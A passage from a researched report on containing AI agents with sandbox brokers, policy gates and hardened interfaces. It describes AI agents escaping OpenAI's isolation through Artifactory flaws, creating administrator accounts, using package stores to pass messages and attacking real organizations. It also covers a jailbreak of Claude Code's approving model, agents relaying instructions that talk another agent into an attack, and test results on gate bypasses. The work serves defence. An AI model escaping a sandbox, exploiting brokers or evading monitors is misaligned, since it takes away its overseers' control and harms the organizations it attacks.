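The medium rating for request forgery is reasonable for an ordinary company whose staff already have internet access. At OpenAI, such a flaw was enough to defeat the network isolation. Severity scores were also too low for the flaw that left the network open when Claude Code's allowlist was empty. Someone who uses a general product as a sandbox boundary therefore can't rely on standard severity ratings to decide which of its flaws matter most.

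JFrog listed 43 Artifactory flaws between July 27 and August 28, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. As with the browser bugs, the increase probably reflects better searching more than worse code. OpenAI's models found several of these flaws during its review, though JFrog's list does not include who reported each one.

Most of the 43 summaries concern missing permission checks, faulty authentication, or requests and files that end up where they shouldn't. None describes memory corruption. Artifactory could therefore satisfy Chromium's Rule of 2 and still be an unsafe broker for hostile agents.

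JFrog published the last flaw on the list on August 28 and rated it critical. Under Artifactory's default settings, it could let anyone with network access to the server become an administrator. According to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), attackers were reportedly exploiting the flaw, and the US government added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on September 2. Nobody has connected those attacks to OpenAI's agents, but an organization that had installed every July fix would still have had an Artifactory server that hostile code could take over.

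### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research containers' access to Artifactory. Responders disabled 311 package stores that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all of them outbound network access. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model most responsible for the intrusion.

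OpenAI's longer-term plan has several parts that bear on brokers:

- High-risk or untrusted code must run in virtual machines.
- Two independent sets of network controls limit what that code can reach, one at the sandbox and the other across the wider group of machines.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed code can still reach.
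- New controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

The rule against indirect access and the removal of Artifactory address the escape most directly. Virtual machines alone would not have prevented it, since agents already had root access to one on July 9 and still needed Artifactory to get out. A second set of network controls would also have failed if it had made the same exception for Artifactory. Such controls help only if they limit where both the agents and the supporting services can connect.

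OpenAI is also developing tools to stop a whole class of tests quickly. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the test would continue unless someone found a reason to stop it.

Restoring production safeguards would reduce the risk that a model attacks infrastructure. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to do so when they had its production instructions and surrounding software. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and a rare behavior can still occur when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. Some capability tests also require OpenAI to turn safeguards off, which leaves containment to the sandbox and its brokers.

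OpenAI still uses a similar broker, a cached internet service called WebCache, which fetches material from the internet for code that cannot reach it directly. High-risk workloads may use the service when a specific task requires it, and OpenAI can let other research workloads use it to fetch live pages, case by case. In May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to write to Hugging Face with leaked credentials and set up a relay to other websites. OpenAI now applies stricter controls to such access.

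## Research designs that put a small gate between agent and system

Artifactory had far more features than an agent needs to install a package, and agents attacked the extra ones. Several research designs from 2026 instead put a small, purpose-built program between the agent and the system to decide which of the agent's actions take effect.

### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies an old rule of financial control, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Four components share the work:

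- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.
- The executor, which holds the privileges, runs only what the gate has approved.
- The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

In Jing, the gate checks requests and the executor carries them out, whereas OpenSSH's monitor did both. Its implementation has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, about a fifth the size of OpenSSH's privileged code, not counting the Python interpreter.

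An agent can send the gate an ordinary shell command, but shell commands are hard to check because the same file can have many names, one command can contain others, and the shell rewrites parts of a command before running it. Jing's design therefore also accepts structured requests, which contain an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and arguments of known types, much like Chromium's typed Mojo messages. The gate can check these fields without interpreting shell syntax.

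Structured requests make the kind of misreading that defeated Claude Code's hostname filter less likely, but still possible. Jing later moved the gate to Linux in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) and found that two programs producing the same type of record gave one field different roles, so the gate could allow a request from one program and deny the same request from the other. A fixed list of operations also can't cover everything a coding agent does, and the full design still accepts shell commands.

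### Approvals tied to exact bytes

An agent could write a script, wait for the gate to read and approve it, and then change the file before the executor runs it. Jing's first version had this weakness because it tied each approval to the description of the request. In a test of seven variations of this attack, two deleted a decoy file.

The gate now stores a digest of the script with the approval. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The executor recomputes it just before running the script and stops if the two digests differ. None of the seven variations worked after this change. Across a wider set of attacks on approvals, the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

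Each approval also works only once. An earlier version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and the current version blocked them all. The executor itself records each use, so a failure elsewhere cannot make an old approval valid again.

An action can have a different effect if something around it has changed, even if its own bytes have not. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), another design that ties approvals to the exact action, therefore includes a fingerprint of the data on which the decision relied. The executor rejects the approval if that data has changed.

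### What 313 test cases showed

Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous requests, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 cases that broke part of the system to see whether it would refuse safely. The main attack figures cover the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
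|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-part design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with an operating system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The gate and its companion components still let through nearly a third of the disguised attacks. An ordinary sandbox stopped most of the others, and Jing warns against crediting the architecture with that improvement. These figures count any request the gate refers to a person as a successful attack, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. A careful human reviewer would stop more of the attacks.

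The sandbox also caused all six wrongly refused tasks. The gate approved work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox did not let the agent write there, so the executor failed. Jing's raw count was 11 refusals, or 20.4%, but five occurred only because the test's model of the sandbox treated reading as writing.

Jing also told three language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, and reports that 94.7% of disguised attacks succeeded against them. The same counting rule inflates this number. In the follow-up, Jing ran a similar test on 99 requests that the gate refuses, and counted asking for approval separately from acting. The three models would usually have acted without asking on 4%, 24% and 53% of the requests. Telling models to seek approval is still a poor safeguard, but a much better one than the 94.7% figure suggests.

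### Running the attacks for real

The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks through the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the model had predicted a rate of only 3.0% for those 66 attacks. Across all 94, it predicted five successes and five occurred, but they were entirely different attacks. The model and the real sandbox agreed on 89.4% of individual attacks, but only because most attacks failed in both.

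The model therefore could not identify which attacks would work, and the similar totals may be a coincidence. Five successes in 66 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 17%. The 7.7% figure is best read as a rough estimate for this set of attacks, and is little help in predicting what a new attack would do.

Only one of the five successes was a clear escape. The sandbox blocked writes outside the agent's workspace on every drive, but blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace, contrary to the model's assumption that a sandbox that refuses writes also refuses deletions. Three of the other successes deleted files inside the workspace, and the agent's temporary files contaminated the result of the fifth.

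Comparing runs with and without the sandbox gives firmer evidence. In 88 valid pairs of runs, 45 attacks that the sandbox had stopped went ahead without it, and no attack was stopped only when the sandbox was off. This supports the claim that the sandbox provides much of the protection, although the exact success rate remains uncertain.

The tests also found four defects that design review had missed. Two were the weaknesses in approvals. Another was that the log lost almost a third of its entries when eight programs wrote to it at once. The last was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, which was easy to miss because the refusals looked like strict enforcement.

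The Linux study measured real effects from the start. Without the gate, 25 of 65 test scripts did something they should not have. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. A standard Linux access-control profile with the same policy still allowed eight of the 25 effects, partly because permission to write in a folder also lets a program destroy its contents. Jing wrote both the rules and the tests, so they may share blind spots.

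### Sandlock leaves most decisions to the kernel

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for the commands an agent runs on a developer's Linux machine. The kernel enforces every rule that Sandlock can settle before a command starts. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles only what depends on the command's behavior.

Sandlock needs no administrator rights. It relies on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets even an unprivileged process restrict itself (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Before a command starts, its process permanently gives up access. A second kernel feature, seccomp, blocks some system calls and sends others to the supervisor.

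| Decision | Who enforces it |
|---|---|
| Which files a command can read or write | Kernel |
| Which TCP ports it can contact, if the host doesn't matter | Kernel |
| Which system calls the policy always forbids | Kernel |
| Which hosts and web addresses it can contact | Supervisor |
| How many processes and how much memory it can use | Supervisor |
| Whether to keep or discard its file changes | Supervisor |

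When a command tries to connect to a host, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the command can't substitute another address after the check. Chromium's broker similarly protects file requests by checking the file it has actually opened.

The supervisor cannot start a new program on the command's behalf in this way. If a policy depends on the program's arguments, the supervisor first freezes every process that could change them, and refuses the call if it can't. Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and doesn't support wildcards, so it avoids the kind of allowlist entry that caused trouble in Claude Code.

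Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust and adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. The Redis database handled about 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. A message that needs the supervisor's approval takes 55 microseconds per round trip instead of 20, but a call to a language model takes thousands of times longer.

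Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock blocked and allowed what its policy specified, such as reading a private file, and all ten passed. The checks did not test whether hostile code could deceive or take over the supervisor.

### What an attacker gains by taking over the gate

Neither design has been tested against a compromised gate, because both studies assume that this won't happen. Jing assumes that an attacker cannot modify the gate, its policy or the log. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's own runtime software, and leave kernel flaws out of scope.

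In Jing's design, an attacker who controlled the gate could approve anything. The executor's checks of the digest and the single-use record would still pass, because they only detect changes to an approved request. The auditor might detect the problem later, but the gate's log entries would no longer be reliable. The main remaining limit would be the operating system sandbox, which can block an action even after the gate has approved it.

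That sandbox also helps protect the gate. Keeping the gate and its records out of reach takes as much care as writing the rules. In an early test with the sandbox switched off, two attacks escaped the test copy and deleted a protected file from the live system. In the Linux study, the test scripts could write to the log's location, and one script wiped 47 entries.

Sandlock's supervisor runs with the authority of the user who started it. An attacker who took it over would not gain administrator rights, but could probably read the user's files and use the network freely. The spyware in Operation ForumTroll apparently needed no more access than that. The kernel's restrictions on the confined command would remain, but they do not apply to the supervisor.

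Sandlock's published documentation, *sandlock-cli 0.8.3* on Docs.rs, offers two ways to reduce the risk of an attacker taking over the supervisor. One is a mode with no supervisor, which leaves only the kernel's rules, so the user loses the rules about particular hosts and web addresses. The other is to run Sandlock, including its supervisor, inside an outer sandbox that has no supervisor. An attacker who took over the inner supervisor would still face the outer limits, as would an attacker who took over Firecracker's main process. But the outer limits have to be looser because they must allow everything the supervisor needs.

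By default, an attacker who takes over Sandlock's supervisor probably gains more than one who takes over the gate in Jing's sandboxed version. But a single wrong decision is more likely than a takeover, since Python and Rust prevent most memory errors. Sandlock has an advantage in that case, because a command whose connection was wrongly permitted still can't read files that Landlock has closed to it. Only the separate sandbox can stop a command that Jing's gate wrongly approves.

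### Covering every effect

A gate can also fail because an action bypasses it, which violates the principle of complete mediation. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the checks can be spread across several components, such as network proxies and tool gateways, as long as together they leave the agent no way to bypass them.

Pirch and colleagues tried sixteen attacks on four agents and found that a design can easily overlook one channel. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a container with a network filter, which stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page. But the agent could still send unwanted messages to strangers through its chat account, as could the other three. OpenClaw, the most popular of the four, was vulnerable to all sixteen attacks, while IronClaw, designed with security as a main goal, was vulnerable to seven.

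By design, Jing's gate analyzes only files and programs, so it cannot assess the effect of a network request. It also checks each command separately, so it can miss cases where one command changes what the next one does.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tries to close such gaps by judging a command by what it does instead of by its text. Tether runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It then works out which files the command read, copied or tried to upload. If the policy permits all of this, Tether keeps the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

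Tether also tracks where data has been. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not a company's inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, Tether marks the report as sensitive and blocks an upload command that it would have allowed before the copy.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents, 344 with attacks and 1,590 without. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of in-scope ordinary runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Tether cannot follow what happens inside background daemons or databases, which limits its scope. It can detect and block contact with them, but if it does, developers who need Docker would face the same problem as Cursor's users.

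Wider coverage also means more code to trust. Tether depends on the kernel, the system-call recorder, the temporary file system, the proxy, the code that interprets the recordings, and the tools that check and run its policies. Sistla and colleagues proved that its rules combine correctly, for example that an added permission can't override an existing refusal. But those proofs start from the list of actions Tether has inferred, so if it misses a copy, the rules can work correctly and still allow a leak.

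### Writing a policy for an open-ended task

Even a gate that intercepts every action needs rules for what to allow, and these are hard to set in advance when an agent's task can change along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the most important rules often use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. The operating system can detect that a program is opening a file, but that gives little indication of whether the user would approve.

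A language model could translate the user's request into formal rules, but the rules might not match what the user meant. The translation is also hard to check because the request is often ambiguous. The gate would enforce the rules exactly, including any mistakes in them.

Some designs don't need a complete policy in advance. Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that installs packages and then runs tests. The installation needs the network, but the tests may not, and nobody knows beforehand when the agent will switch. Sandlock lets the software that runs the agent watch for the switch and then withdraw network access. It doesn't rely on recognizing forbidden programs by name, because hostile code can rename them.

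Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions, so the stage that reads private data has no network access. Someone still has to find a division that works, and a compromised stage can pass misleading data to the next.

An agent can also declare what it intends to do, but *AgentCap* (2026) does not trust that declaration, because the model supplies it. Its policy instead checks where important details came from. For example, it can allow a payment to someone the user named and refuse one to a recipient named in a document the agent read. This suits payments, where one or two details determine most of the risk. A coding agent's request may be an entire script, and it is much harder to say which parts of a script need a trusted source.

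Sistla and colleagues used the same policy of about two dozen rules for every test task and changed only the labels that marked files as sensitive. This suggests that a general policy can work if it focuses on where data may go and someone labels the data correctly. They still describe writing a realistic policy as "tedious and error-prone". Their software can prove that a policy meets a stated condition, such as no network access after reading a secret file, but the user has to think of the condition.

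## Measures that reduce broker flaws

Most defensive measures help mainly with one of the three kinds of failure (memory corruption, confused deputies and overbroad policies), so a broker needs several measures.

| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected pointers | Memory corruption | Extra memory and processor time |
| Memory-safe languages | Memory corruption | Rewriting code and connecting it to older code |
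| Confining a library within a process | Memory corruption | Checking what the library returns |
| Moving work into service processes | Memory corruption | More processes and more interfaces |
| Testing the code that acts on messages | Memory corruption | Writing a test harness for each part |
| Narrow capabilities | Confused deputy | Redesigning how programs make requests |
| Formal verification | Confused deputy | Writing a specification and proofs |
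| Separate credentials for each task | Overbroad policy | Issuing and withdrawing credentials |
| Refusal by default | Overbroad policy | Legitimate work that fails |

Removing an interface and adding a second, independent control can help with all three kinds of failure.

### MiraclePtr and the fall in gesture bugs

MiraclePtr, which Google began deploying in Chrome in 2022, protects against use-after-free errors. These errors are dangerous because the program may reuse the freed memory, and an attacker who can influence its new contents can change the behavior of any code that still uses the old pointer.

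With MiraclePtr, Chrome counts the protected pointers that refer to each block of memory. If the program frees a block while its count is above zero, Chrome sets the memory aside and doesn't reuse it until the count reaches zero. Zheng and colleagues explain that a use-after-free error on a protected object then becomes an ordinary bug that attackers cannot exploit. The programmer's mistake is still there, so Chrome may still crash or behave oddly.

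Most of Chrome's gesture-related bugs were use-after-free errors, so any effect should show up there. Reports of these bugs rose from 2 in 2016 to a peak of 112 in 2022, then fell to 47 in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 7 in 2025.

The timing suggests that MiraclePtr caused the fall, which began just after Google deployed it. The fall was also in the class of bug that MiraclePtr was most likely to affect. Reports of IPC bugs kept rising until 2023, so the fall was not simply due to researchers losing interest in browsers.

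However, part of the fall may come from how people classify and look for bugs. Once a protected use-after-free error counts as an ordinary bug, it disappears from the security reports even if programmers make it as often as before. Researchers who hope for a reward also have less reason to look for it. Other changes to Chrome in the same years may also have helped, and the yearly totals don't separate their effects. A stronger test would compare errors involving protected pointers with errors involving unprotected ones over the same period.

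Users are safer if attackers can't exploit a bug, whatever its label, but reclassification makes the fall weak evidence that the code has improved. Zheng and colleagues say that the underlying defects persist and that developers still test this part of Chrome poorly.

The protection uses some extra memory for the counts and for the blocks that Chrome sets aside, and some processor time to keep the counts correct. It covers only pointers that programmers have converted to the new type, and it doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a block. It also has no effect on confused-deputy errors such as the 2025 handle flaw.

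### Memory-safe languages in browsers

Writing code in a memory-safe language avoids most memory errors. Chromium approves Java on Android, Swift on iOS, and Rust for third-party libraries, such as the one it uses to generate QR codes. It also approves JavaScript and WebAssembly, but does not use them in its most privileged processes.

Chromium replaced its JSON reader in stages. On Android, it first added a Java program that vetted incoming JSON before the C++ reader handled it. Java was attractive because starting another sandboxed process is particularly resource-intensive on Android. The later Rust reader made this step unnecessary.

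A program written in a memory-safe language can still run memory-unsafe code. Many Android functions that programmers call from Java are thin wrappers around C++ code, so the Chromium project does not count them as memory-safe. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections. The project accepts such sections only if they are as small as possible, sit behind a safe interface, and document the conditions they rely on. Experts must also be able to verify each section without studying the rest of the program.

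Some of the best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more new code in safe languages. Google did not have to rewrite most of the old code, which makes the approach more practical for something as large as Chrome's browser process. Android gained other protections in the same period, though, so safe languages may not account for the whole decline.

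### Confining a library inside a process

Developers can't quickly rewrite every C and C++ library they depend on. Running each library in its own sandboxed process is safer, but every call must then cross between processes, which is slow and complicated. Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, describe an alternative with less overhead that confines code to one region of a process's memory.

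Firefox isolates some of its libraries with RLBox, a framework that Narayan and colleagues developed. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, which restricts it to reading and writing its own region of memory. If an attacker uses a malicious font to take over the font library, they control that region but not the rest of the process. Firefox has used RLBox for font, XML and audio-decoding libraries.

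A hijacked library can still return harmful data. RLBox therefore marks all data from the library as tainted, and the compiler helps programmers catch unchecked uses of it. The compiler cannot verify that the checks they write are good enough.

Isolating a library works best when it has a clear job and a limited connection to the rest of the browser. RLBox might suit some of the file-reading code that remains in privileged processes, but a JavaScript engine is too closely tied to the browser to separate as cleanly.

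### Making the broker smaller

A browser process can also hand risky work to a process with less privilege. Chrome's Safe Browsing feature, which looks for dangerous downloads, examines ZIP files in a sandboxed process that returns only a structured result. Another service decodes several common data formats in the same way.

Chrome has already moved its network code, at roughly 4.5 million lines, and its graphics code, at 33 million, into their own processes. But the utility processes, which handle smaller tasks such as printing, contain only about 280,000 lines, compared with 12 million in the browser process.

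Zheng and colleagues located 112 Chrome bugs in code that acts on messages. Ten were in the directory for separate services, which mostly run with moderate privilege. An attacker who exploits one of these ten usually still has to get past another boundary, whereas most of the other bugs led straight to the browser process. These counts support moving code out of the browser process, but they don't show that the code has fewer errors after the move.

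Removing a feature is more reliable, because its memory errors, permission checks and policy rules go with it, as when browsers dropped Flash. Adding features introduces new flaws. Reports of WebAssembly bugs stayed in single digits through 2023, then jumped to 37 in 2024 as browsers added several major WebAssembly features. These bugs were inside the renderer, but each new feature in a broker carries the same risk. Old features are difficult to remove because somebody usually depends on them, as with the nearly obsolete part of QEMU that Dinaburg's agent exploited.

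When a feature has to stay, developers can test the code that acts on its messages, much of which Chromium's fuzzers never run. Coverage is even lower for some of the code that connects Chrome to hardware, at about 1% for Bluetooth and 9% for WebHID, which lets web pages use devices such as game controllers. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing harnesses for such neglected code because this finds more bugs for the effort than improving fuzzers for the whole browser.

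### New boundaries create new flaws

Splitting a program can introduce new vulnerabilities. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre et al., 2023) examines the mistakes that appear when developers divide existing programs into compartments. The parts of an undivided program trust the data they exchange, and after the split one part may still trust data from another that an attacker may now control.

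Lefeuvre and colleagues built a fuzzer called ConfFuzz that alters data as it crosses a possible boundary. They used it on 25 popular applications, at 36 interfaces where a developer might plausibly divide them, and found 629 vulnerabilities. Many of these would matter only if somebody split the program at that point without adding checks, but one was a decade-old vulnerability in sudo, a program that runs commands with superuser privilege.

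Lefeuvre and colleagues found that larger interfaces did not have more of these flaws than smaller ones. The number of request types a broker accepts is therefore an unreliable guide to its safety, since even a short list can involve pointers or complicated shared data. They also found that simple checks did not always make a boundary safe, so developers may have to redesign the interface.

Bars and colleagues found similar problems at a boundary that Google designed for security. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, keeps most of the objects that scripts can reach in a sandboxed region of memory. Google built this sandbox because many V8 vulnerabilities begin as logic errors in the compiler that turns scripts into machine code. Writing that compiler in Rust would not help, because the same logic errors could still produce machine code that corrupts memory.

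V8's designers assume that an attacker controls everything in the sandboxed region, so they keep ordinary pointers out of it. An object there refers to another by its distance from the start of the region, or by its position in a protected table elsewhere. Trusted code outside still has to read data from the region, and it can behave incorrectly if it uses a false length or position without checking it.

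Ordinary fuzzers send a program hostile input from outside, so they do not test what happens after an attacker has taken over the sandbox. Bars and colleagues' tool, SBxBrk, instead changes values in the sandboxed region as trusted code reads them. It found 19 security bugs that could let an attacker corrupt memory outside the sandbox. Some arose because trusted code read the same value twice without checking whether it had changed in between. Jing's first policy gate had a similar flaw, since it did not check whether a script had changed after approval.

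Neither study is a reason to avoid splitting programs, because an attacker usually has more work to do against a flawed boundary than against none. But each new compartment needs tests that start with a hostile program already inside it.

### Narrower authority

Capabilities, such as the single-site cookie interface that Chrome gives each renderer, make it harder to trick a broker into granting the wrong request.

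The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, applies a similar idea to agents. It wants a system to tie each action to whoever requested it, the operation, the resource and any conditions. In its example, an agent's permissions limited which part of a booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A network filter would not detect the problem, because the agent was allowed to contact the service.

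CoSAI also says that authority should shrink each time one agent or program delegates work to another. OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential did not meet this standard. However, narrow permissions require the service to enforce fine distinctions, and many existing services can't.

Separate credentials for each task limit the damage when a policy allows too much. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends restricting each credential to the operation that needs it and separating read and write permissions. An agent that only needs to inspect a database then can't delete it, even if a document persuades the agent to try. The advice is plausible, but Docker sells agent sandboxes and offers it as guidance, not as an experimental result.

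Willison (2026) describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno that, like Docker's, keeps real secrets outside. The customer also lists the servers each secret applies to, and a proxy inserts the secret only in requests to those servers. This makes a secret hard to steal, but the agent can still use it through the proxy, so the secret also needs narrow permissions. The software that issues and stores these credentials becomes another privileged program to protect.

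### Refusal by default and a second control

Three incidents at Anthropic show why network access should be closed by default. In July 2026, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. Willison reports that Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real organizations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment had left the connection open.

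This happened without anyone having to defeat a sandbox. If the environment had blocked traffic by default, the misunderstanding would probably have left Claude offline, which is much safer. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to *ai safety vs security*, a blog essay about these incidents.

A default refusal has to cover every channel, including those that people rarely think of as network access. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of named servers.

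Refusing by default also blocks useful work, and users may respond by allowing far more access than they need. Cursor's staff suggested this to customers who could not reach Docker. Users are more likely to keep the policy if they can easily add a narrow exception.

Any broker may have an undiscovered flaw, so a second control should keep working if the first fails. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, has several controls outside the container where the agent runs. As Green describes the design, the agent has no access to stored credentials. Classifiers assess whether its proposed actions are safe, but a component called Sentinel makes the decisions using fixed rules.

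Separate components can still share a point of failure. If Sentinel relies on a classifier, an attacker who deceives the classifier may not need to defeat Sentinel. OpenAI's two layers of network controls would fail together if both relied on the same proxy. A designer can test for this by assuming an attacker fully controls the broker and listing what the attacker still can't do.

A drawback of the second control is that operators must keep two policies consistent. In Jing's tests, the gate and the operating system sandbox applied different rules to a temporary folder, and legitimate tasks failed.

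### Quark's proof

Testing can find errors in a broker but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

Jang, Tatlock and Lerner applied formal verification to a browser, Quark, in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (2012). Quark ran web pages with WebKit, an existing engine far too large to verify, in sandboxed processes that could reach files, cookies and the network only through requests to a small kernel. This kernel was Quark's broker, separate from the operating system's kernel. Jang and colleagues wrote it in Coq, software that checks every step of a proof.

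A formal proof for the Quark browser showed that one tab could not interfere with another, that cookies stayed with their own sites, and that the address bar showed the right address. These guarantees held even if an attacker had taken over WebKit, because the proof did not depend on how WebKit behaved. Quark could run complicated sites such as Gmail, although it left out some standard browser features.

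Most of the work went into the proofs. In 2014, a group that included all three of Quark's designers introduced Reflex, a programming language for this kind of broker that generates proofs automatically. They used it to build and verify a browser kernel, a web server and a remote-login server like OpenSSH. None of these needed handwritten proofs, which had made up more than 80% of the code in earlier versions of similar systems. However, Reflex could express only certain kinds of program and property.

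No major browser has since replaced its privileged process with a fully verified one. Chrome's browser process does far more than Quark's kernel did, and its developers change it constantly, so they would have to keep updating the specification and proofs. A small gate for agents, such as Jing's, would be more realistic to verify.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about everything outside the program. If someone had verified Chrome's handle code using a description of Windows that left out pseudo handles, the proof could have been correct and the 2025 escape would still have worked.

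### Whether hardening can contain capable agents

The incidents of 2026 have made some people doubt that better brokers will be enough. Schneier, a security expert, introduced Dinaburg's virtual machine experiment with the words "It won't work". Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called in October for contained systems with "limits we can test".

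Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to judge a dispute between security specialists and alignment researchers. As he describes it, the security specialists think AI companies simply need to build sandboxes properly. The alignment researchers expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to get around any sandbox, so they think the only lasting solution is an agent that does not want to escape.

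He sides with the security specialists about what has happened so far. He thinks the companies have contained their agents so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame, and that OpenAI effectively had no security team with clear authority to overrule its researchers and secure their training and evaluation runs. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, is harsher. He believes an openly available model from 2025, given suitable tools, could have escaped in the same way and attacked most networks.

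But Green doubts that good sandboxes will be enough, because useful agents need information and often a live internet connection. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls whose front gate stays open to visitors and packages all day. The walls force all traffic through the gate, where somebody still has to inspect it. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so the inspector would have to be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one. The company would then have to trust that model, and if it knew how to build a model it could trust, it would need the sandbox less.

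Some evidence supports this worry. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and found that it often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Willison describes another case, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model that approves Claude Code's actions in automatic mode and reported an attack that succeeded about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the approving model blocked the attempt.

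Green's argument applies best to decisions that require judgment, such as whether a message contains hidden instructions. Much of a broker's work doesn't. A broker can use fixed rules to compare a script with its approved digest, reject a pseudo handle or verify the signature on a login token. Several of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory involved checks like these, and engineers can fix them without first solving alignment.

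*ai safety vs security* makes a related case for fixed rules, arguing that a security fix must work every time and that model-based defences do not. In a benchmark that an Anthropic employee cited as evidence of success against prompt injection, the best model still failed in 2% of cases when attackers had 15 attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 500 attempts. Real attempts do not meet those conditions, but a program can make 500 quickly. The essay recommends running cybersecurity tests only on computers with no internet access.

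Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the strongest case for containment in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that additional spending on control is likely to achieve more than the same spending on alignment. But they expect control to keep pace with improving agents only if companies invest in research, turn the results into usable tools, and reorganize so that staff adopt them. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

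They are probably right about the Hugging Face incident, since a disconnected package server would have closed the agents' main route out. Green's doubts are more convincing for a personal assistant that has to read a stranger's email and send a reply, because no fixed rule can say which replies its owner would want.

Companies may also cancel out the benefit of better controls by giving agents more power. Anthropic wrote in May that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine at the company. It said that better safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one could do keeps growing.

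Green worries most that self-copying malicious instructions could spread through email and shared documents among millions of personal assistants. Each assistant would stay in its sandbox and use only the access its owner had granted, so its broker would have no forbidden request to refuse. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass such instructions from one agent to the next, although Green knew of no case outside experiments. In one exchange before the Hugging Face attack, an agent that had called the attack "clearly unethical" changed its mind after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.
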